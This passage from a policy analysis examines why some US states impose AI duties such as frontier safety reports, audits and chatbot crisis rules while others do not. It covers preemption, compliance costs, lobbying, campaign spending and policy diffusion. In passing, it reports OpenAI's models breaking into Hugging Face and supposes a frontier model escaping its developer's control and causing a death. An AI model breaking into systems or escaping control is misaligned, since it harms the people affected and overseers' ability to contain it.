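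The administration has also moved closer to some of the state rules it set out to oppose. Its Super Intelligence Force, a White House group on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. This will make it harder to argue in court that Illinois's yearly audit is an intolerable burden.

### The argument for one national rule

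The case for a single federal rule is strongest for frontier models. A company trains one model for the whole country, and a catastrophe that began with it wouldn't be confined to one state. The federal government has the intelligence agencies and a much larger technical staff, and only a federal order could remove a dangerous model from every state at once. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill the White House opposed, accepts part of this argument. Keith reports that he told a panel on December 1 that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

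The present system also faces a democratic objection. If California's rules become the national standard in practice, people in the other 49 states have to live with decisions by legislators they didn't elect. Their own representatives in Congress would at least have a vote on a federal law.

Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the same panel that some duties also conflict. His example was laws that require companies to verify ages while limiting the personal data they may collect or keep to do so. Such conflicts are a better argument for preemption than the number of state laws, because a company can't resolve them by following the strictest law.

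### The argument for state authority

Congress has spent years discussing AI without passing comprehensive rules, while states have acted. Preempting state laws before a federal standard takes effect would leave a gap in regulation. Even the SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures for 18 months. Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The Hugging Face break-in exposed a hole in SB 53's reporting rule only about ten months after California's governor signed the law. A state that can amend its law next session can fix such a hole much sooner than one that has to wait for Congress.

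State laws have also improved the federal bills. The July FRONTIER Act borrowed SB 53's computing threshold and much of its definition of catastrophic risk. It also adopted the idea of a yearly audit, which Illinois had enacted that month, and closed the gap all three states had left on stolen model weights. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had much less state law to draw on and improve.

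The most persuasive reason for keeping state authority is that a federal law works only if the administration in office is willing to enforce it. The July bill let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model but didn't require him to, and it would have displaced the state laws whether he acted or not. It also let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and seek penalties, which reduces the risk of non-enforcement. A federal law that set only minimum standards would reduce that risk further, because a state could still respond if the federal government did nothing.

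For frontier models, then, a strong federal law that sets minimum standards and lets states exceed them looks better than either the present system or overriding state laws without replacing them. Butler, who wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, told the panel that ordinary conflict preemption could handle state duties that truly contradict federal ones. This answers much of the industry's argument, but it wouldn't resolve contradictions between two states' laws unless Congress also legislated on the subject.

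### What the patchwork costs

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends much more on a forecast of economic growth than on the cost of complying with state laws. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

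A newer CCIA report attributes higher costs to varying definitions, obligations and enforcement standards. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, a summary by Jones (2026), gives no figure for those costs. No independent study seems to have measured the cost of differences between state AI laws.

The closest official estimate of what a patchwork of state laws costs companies concerns privacy. A 2019 assessment for California's Justice Department put the initial cost of complying with the state's new privacy law at about $55 billion. That suggests a single state can impose large costs, but it doesn't show how much a national law would have saved, since companies would have had to comply with that law too. The cost of a patchwork is only the extra amount companies pay to follow many laws instead of one equally strict law.

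That difference probably depends on a company's size. In this example, with invented figures, a frontier developer follows three state laws and a chatbot startup follows twelve:

| | Frontier developer | Chatbot startup |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $2 million |
| Yearly cost of separate state laws | $10 million | $180,000 |
| Yearly cost of one equally strict national law | $7 million | $30,000 |
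| Saving | $3 million | $150,000 |
| Saving as a share of revenue | 0.03% | 7.5% |

One national law would save the developer more money than the startup, but the developer would hardly notice because it would still need an auditor and a safety team. For the startup, the cost of having lawyers read twelve statutes could decide whether it enters those states. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, and Anthropic backed the Massachusetts Senate's stricter plan. They would be unlikely to do this if state frontier laws were ruinous.

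Schruers similarly said that smaller businesses might withdraw from some states. The July FRONTIER Act would have done little for these businesses, even though they have the best claim to relief from the patchwork of state laws. It would have preempted rules for the few companies that train frontier models but preserved state laws protecting minors, which include many of the chatbot rules that startups have to follow. The White House has also said it won't target state laws that protect children.

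## Why some states impose broad duties and most do not

Congress's leading AI bills would leave stronger state laws in force, so the differences between states will probably last. This table shows the main duties that states place on AI providers and online services, including those that start in 2027 or later:

| State | Party in control | Tell users something | Report to the state on the company's own systems | Monitor users | Report users to the police |
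|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Democratic | Yes | Incidents, risk summaries, crisis referrals | Crises and ages | No |
| New York | Democratic | Yes | Incidents and risk summaries | Crises and ages | No |
| Illinois | Democratic | Published safety documents | Incidents, risk summaries, audits | No | No |
| Colorado | Democratic | Yes | Yearly chatbot reports | Crises and ages | No |
| Connecticut, Hawaii, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | Democratic | Yes | None identified | Crises | No |
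| Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Republican | Yes | None identified | Crises | No |
| Texas | Republican | Government and health care only | Only on demand | Ages | No |
| Utah | Republican | On request or in high-risk uses | None identified | Ages | No |
| Louisiana, Florida | Republican | No general chatbot rule | None identified | Ages, mainly on pornography sites | No |
| Maine | Democratic | Yes | None identified | No | No |
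| Massachusetts | Democratic | No general chatbot rule | Proposed by the Senate | No | No |

Only four of these states require regular reports on a company's own systems, and Democrats control all four. Monitoring is more common and is found in both Democratic and Republican states.

The monitoring laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are also broad mandates, because they have the widest definitions and probably cover general assistants such as ChatGPT. With the three frontier states, that makes eight states with broad mandates. Georgia, Hawaii, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington could also count if courts interpret their narrower definitions broadly.

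An explanation has to account for why a few Democratic states require companies to report on themselves, while states of both parties require them to monitor users.

### Party control and market size

The states that impose reporting duties have party control in common, and they also have large economies. California, New York and Illinois have the three largest economies among states under full Democratic control. Texas and Florida are also among the country's five largest state economies, but Republicans run them and neither has a frontier law. Size probably matters because a developer can't easily give up California's customers, though it might withdraw a product from Rhode Island. Three states are too few to prove this, and the Massachusetts Senate wants stricter rules than any state has enacted, even though the state's economy is much smaller than Texas's.

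Party control is a poor predictor of which states impose monitoring duties. Republican Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have some of the broadest chatbot laws, while Democratic Maine requires only a disclosure.

Whether a state imposes broad duties may depend more on a bill's subject than on its sponsors' party. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and on a study of early AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It reports that AI bills attracted support from both parties when sponsors could attach them to uncontroversial subjects and rely on nonpartisan experts, but that this support narrowed as AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties.

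Only about 2% of the legislators contacted for the survey replied, so it is weak evidence about legislators in general. But the argument fits later events. Republicans who would oppose a law on algorithmic discrimination can support one that protects children from chatbots.

### What the statistical studies find

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statistical study. It covers 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27, and tests which conditions made a state more likely to pass one. It also examines more than 1,700 votes cast by individual legislators in 32 roll calls.

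In the model, a Democrat had a 99.8% chance of voting for a bill that protected consumers from AI, and a Republican had an 84% chance. There was no clear party difference on other AI bills, many of which promoted economic development. The 16-point gap probably understates the disagreement, because bills that reach a final vote usually pass, and the data leave out bills that party leaders block earlier, such as Utah's HB 286.

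The results for whole states are much less certain. Parinandi and colleagues report their estimates as changes in the logarithm of the odds, which are hard to interpret directly. This table converts three of them for a state that would otherwise have a 10% chance of passing its first AI law in a given year:

| Change | Estimated chance after the change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats control the whole state government | 50% | 8% to 92% |
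| Unemployment is one percentage point higher | 4% | 1% to 10% |
| A neighboring state already has an AI law | 21% | 4% to 62% |

The estimated effect of Democratic control is large, but the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to extremely large. This much uncertainty is expected, since the model uses 15 explanatory factors to account for at most 27 laws.

The researchers suggest that legislators avoid AI bills in hard times because voters associate AI with lost jobs. They also found that inflation made new laws less likely, but they used the national rate. Because that rate is the same for every state in a given year, it might help explain when states act, but it can't explain why California acted and Texas didn't.

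Many of the laws in the study were also unlike the duties that companies now face. One was a Utah initiative to bring universities and businesses together on AI research. Newer work has the same problem, because a count of all AI bills can make a state look strict when it has mainly set up committees. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study*, classified 3,124 state AI bills and found that 61.7% were regulatory, while one in four only created measures such as task forces, studies and reports.

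*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 bills to find which combinations of conditions went with many or few introductions. States that leaned Democratic and had young populations introduced many bills, as did states with high incomes and Democratic governors. Republican-leaning states tended to introduce few. The method doesn't estimate the size of each condition's effect.

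States that introduce many bills are evidently not always the ones that impose broad duties. Six states met both descriptions of a high-activity state: California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington. Only three of them have frontier laws. The study predicted little activity across the conservative heartland, but within months three states there, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, passed broad chatbot laws.

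Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, covered more than 600 bills and found that they were significantly more likely to pass when their sponsors were politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. This helps explain how Republicans can pass AI laws in Republican states. It doesn't explain why Utah's HB 286 failed, since its Republican sponsor had a Republican legislature and governor.

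### Governors and legislatures

Governors of both parties have stopped or weakened broad bills. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act, Polis pressed for changes to Colorado's law, and Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill on high-risk AI. Parinandi and colleagues found that the governor's party had no significant effect, which fits these cases. But vetoes don't explain inaction in the many states where no broad bill reached the governor. In Florida, the governor wanted more regulation than the House would accept.

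Time and expertise are another possible explanation. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* notes that more professional legislatures have larger staffs, longer sessions and better pay, and that research finds they are more likely to take on complex regulation. The National Conference of State Legislatures classifies ten legislatures as full-time or close to it, including those of California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. But the list also includes Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, none of which has a frontier law. Colorado's legislature meets for only 120 days a year, yet it passed the most ambitious law on AI decisions.

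Statistical studies also disagree on this point. *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026) used a model that compares pairs of states and found that economic capacity and institutional professionalism drove adoption. It covered the security of AI that governments use, so its results may not apply to private companies. Parinandi and colleagues found no clear effect on whether a state passed an AI law. Their paper's supplement even contains weak evidence that bills advanced less far in more professional legislatures.

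Short legislative sessions seem to affect when states pass AI laws more than how broad those laws are. Texas holds a regular session of up to 140 days only in odd-numbered years, but in 2025 that was long enough for legislators to consider a broad AI bill, abandon it and pass a narrower one. The gap between sessions matters more after an unexpected event. Within four months of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials had published detailed proposals. Texas legislators can't take up legislation in response until January 12, 2027, unless the governor calls a special session.

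A short session also makes a bill easier to kill by delay. Utah's session lasts 45 days, and in 2026 it ended about three weeks after the White House sent its letter opposing HB 286.

### AI companies and shocking events

The presence of AI companies could make a state more or less likely to regulate AI. Local companies can lobby against rules, but they also give legislators access to experts and make AI a more pressing local issue. California is home to most of the leading American developers and was the first state to regulate them. Washington has Microsoft and Amazon but no frontier law, while Illinois requires audits even though no leading AI laboratory is based there.

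Kim found that bills were more likely to pass in states with more technology employment, but less likely in states with larger economies. Parinandi and colleagues found weak evidence that larger economies made an AI law more likely. The studies cover different periods and address different questions, so neither refutes the other, but together they give little support to a simple explanation based on industry presence.

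Shocking events influence what states regulate more than which states act. California's second chatbot law is named after Adam Raine, whose death helped make teenage suicide a national political issue. In an earlier, similar case, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company that October. Florida still has no companion chatbot law, while Idaho and Nebraska have each passed one without a comparably famous case.

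The Tumbler Ridge shooting has not led to any American law requiring companies to report threats. An event seems to lead to a law mainly where legislators have a fairly simple remedy ready, such as a crisis link, and enough of them already support it.

### Lobbying and model bills

Lobbying helps explain why California's SB 53 and Colorado's replacement act were much weaker than the first drafts. But lobbying doesn't always stop laws, because companies may prefer to help write a mild law that other states can copy.

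Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found this pattern in chatbot bills introduced in early 2026 in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. The bills closely resembled Oregon's new law but differed from it in ways that favored companies:

- All except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have excluded some products from companies such as Google and Meta.
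- They limited legal action by injured users, in some cases by letting only the attorney general enforce the law.
- They applied the special rules for minors only when a company had fairly definite knowledge of a user's age.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes at a hearing in Hawaii. An official at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said he hadn't seen a model bill but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted. Google and the bills' sponsors didn't answer Transformer's questions about Google's role. The similar wording strongly suggests coordination but doesn't establish who wrote the bills.

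Five of those six states now have companion chatbot laws, and the governor vetoed the bill in the sixth, Arizona. Industry support may therefore have helped chatbot rules spread while limiting what they required. It didn't determine the result everywhere, since Colorado's law goes beyond Oregon's by including age estimation and yearly reports to the attorney general.

Advocacy groups write model bills too. EPIC's chatbot bill has the support of local organizations in states as different as Texas, Vermont and South Carolina.

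Wholesale copying of model bills was rare until at least 2025. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,804 state and federal bills with three model bills. One reportedly came from Workday, which sells human resources software, another from a civil rights group, and the third from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organization that drafts state laws. A bill counted as highly similar if its text closely matched at least ten sentences in a model bill.

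At most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the total, met that test. The number resembling Workday's model fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025, possibly because of bad publicity. But the test is demanding enough to exclude a Connecticut bill that journalists had linked to Workday's model, and it would be unlikely to detect a lobbyist's change to one important definition.

### Campaign money

Both sides of the AI debate are now spending heavily on elections, often through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give money to candidates. Fortune (2026) reported in June that AI-related groups had spent more than $50 million on that year's elections. Groups favoring lighter rules spent $22 million, and those favoring stronger safety rules spent nearly $28 million. Fortune also reported that the companies behind the money had gained very little across 35 elections.

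The largest group on the industry side, Leading the Future, still had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Its main opponent, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by then. That included $20 million from Anthropic, which a spokesman said the group could use only for public education, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

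Most of this money is for congressional races, but some goes to state races. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker of campaign filings, lists separate committees that Meta set up for state races in Texas and for Illinois, and another for California that had $20 million but hadn't yet spent any of it. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First ran advertisements in Florida supporting Byron Donalds for governor because he apparently opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. Donalds had also signaled support for Governor DeSantis's AI bill of rights.

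The campaign spending came too late to explain the first big differences between states. Texas narrowed its bill in the spring of 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September, before the 2026 campaigns began. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026 despite Meta's preparations there. The effect of the spending looks small so far, but it could grow in 2027, when newly elected legislators take up AI bills.

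### Legal risk and federal pressure

Fear of lawsuits affects the design of laws more than the decision to pass them. California's legislators knew about the First Amendment cases against the state's earlier laws, and SB 53 lets companies write their own safety frameworks. Texas passed its app-store law despite obvious constitutional objections. Utah kept its own app-store law but changed who could enforce it after a trade group sued.

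Federal pressure has worked mainly within the president's own party, and only on certain subjects. It helped stop a frontier bill in Utah, but not those in New York and Illinois. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump warned them not to. Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska could join them with little risk of confrontation because the White House had promised not to target state laws that protect children. This is another reason Republican states have passed chatbot rules but not frontier laws.

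### How laws spread between states

Political scientists call the spread of laws from one government to another policy diffusion. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, separated four ways in which it happens and tested them on antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence for all four:

- **Learning:** A government adopts a policy because it has worked elsewhere, either in practice or politically.
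- **Economic competition:** A government considers whether the policy will drive business to its neighbors or, if others have the same rules, make business easier.
- **Imitation:** A government copies another because it wants to resemble it, without much thought about the results.
- **Coercion:** A more powerful government pushes it to act or stops it from acting, for example by withholding money or preempting its laws.

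Shipan and Volden distinguish learning from imitation with two examples. A child who avoids touching a stove after seeing someone burned by it has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because his older brother did is imitating. In their data, imitation faded faster than the other effects, and larger cities were better at learning and less likely to imitate.

Legislators who passed the frontier laws could have learned little from the results of earlier ones. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California's SB 53 became law, and Illinois followed when SB 53 had been in force for only six months. But legislators in other states could learn from Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53 which requirements a governor might reject or accept.

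New York and Illinois also copied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, including the gap that leaves out model theft unless someone is hurt. This looks like imitation, but common definitions also make compliance cheaper, so the two motives are hard to separate. Colorado's retreat is a clearer case of competition, because its officials said they feared losing companies. Utah's HB 286 is the clearest case of coercion, though the White House could apply only political pressure.

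Studies of AI laws find little sign that states follow their neighbors. Parinandi and colleagues found no significant effect from geographic neighbors or states with similar politics, and *Regulating AI in State Governments* found no effect of proximity. Kim found only limited reuse of text between states from one session to the next. This makes sense for software. A smoking ban can send a restaurant's customers to the next town, but a chatbot company in Oregon has no special connection to Idaho. All three studies largely predate the chatbot laws of 2026, which spread much faster and share much more of their wording.

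### Two earlier privacy laws

Two privacy laws show that state innovations can have very different results. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when a security breach exposed their personal data. It took effect in July 2003, and few other states copied it at first.

In early 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, revealed that it had given data to criminals posing as legitimate customers. It initially wrote to about 35,000 Californians, because only California's law required notice. Attorneys general elsewhere demanded notice for their residents too, and ChoicePoint notified roughly 110,000 more people. Many states passed their own notice laws over the next two years. Alabama was the last, in 2018, and Congress still hasn't passed a general federal one.

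Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. Injured people can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one case. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning employees' fingerprints. In 2024, Illinois limited each person to one recovery.

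Texas and Washington also have biometric privacy laws, but they leave enforcement to their attorneys general. No other state has a general biometric law with as broad a right to sue as Illinois's. Illinois's experience suggests that other states will adopt a duty more readily than the large damages attached to it.

AI duties so far resemble these laws to varying degrees:

| AI duty | Closer precedent | Reason |
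|---|---|---|
| Crisis referrals by chatbots | Breach notification | A simple duty that twelve states of both parties adopted in under two years |
| Age checks on pornography sites | Breach notification | Began in one state and reached about half of them in three years |
| Lawsuits by chatbot users | Biometric privacy | Most states with chatbot laws have avoided a broad right to sue |
| Impact assessments for AI decisions | Biometric privacy | Businesses objected to the cost, similar bills failed elsewhere, and Colorado repealed its own |
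| Frontier safety reports | Unclear | Three states share a template, but no Republican state has adopted it |
| Yearly frontier audits | Too early to tell | Only Illinois requires them, and they start in 2028 |

Impact assessment requirements have done even worse than biometric privacy laws, since Illinois at least kept its biometric privacy law. Like breach notification, frontier AI reporting has the advantage that a company already reporting to one state can report to another at little extra cost.

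Breach notification laws spread because ChoicePoint's letters to Californians showed people in other states that they had no right to the same notice. Frontier developers report incidents to officials confidentially, so residents of other states may never know that a report exists. If a serious incident became public and people in Ohio learned that California's government had known about it weeks before theirs, frontier laws might spread much faster.

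### Can other states rely on California?

A state might also do nothing because it can benefit from California's law without passing its own, which economists call free riding. A developer publishes one safety framework on its website, and anyone in Texas can read it. The company is unlikely to train a less safe version of its model just for Texas, so Texans benefit from whatever precautions it takes, and their legislators don't have to write a law, hire staff or risk a lawsuit.

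The argument explains particularly well why the table shows three states with frontier laws but twelve with companion chatbot laws. A frontier developer's precautions protect people everywhere, but a chatbot company can easily limit its age rules or crisis protocol to users in states that require them, so a legislature that wants those protections for its residents has more reason to pass its own law. However, the popularity of child safety could produce the same pattern, and there is little direct evidence that legislators held back because they were relying on California.

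Relying on California's law also has limits. If a frontier model escaped its developer's control and caused a death in Dallas in March 2027, the developer would have to report the incident to California, and to New York and Illinois if their laws cover that model. None of the three laws specifically requires a report to Texas, although the developer might have to warn an appropriate authority there if the danger were imminent.

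The text of SB 53 in AGORA doesn't expressly list other states' governments among those that may receive California's incident reports. Texas's attorney general couldn't enforce SB 53, but he could sue under Texas consumer law if a company's published framework misled Texans. He might not be able to act against a company that broke its promises without deceiving customers.

Illinois's audit requirement counts against the strongest version of the argument, that California's SB 53 is enough for every state. Illinois added an annual check on whether companies follow their frameworks, and legislators in Massachusetts and Utah also wanted their own frontier laws after SB 53 had passed. A state that relies on California's protections also accepts what the law leaves out, including an independent audit requirement.

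But the audits also make free riding more attractive to other states, because companies must publish redacted audit reports. Texans, for example, will be able to read the results of an audit that Illinois required and the developers paid for.
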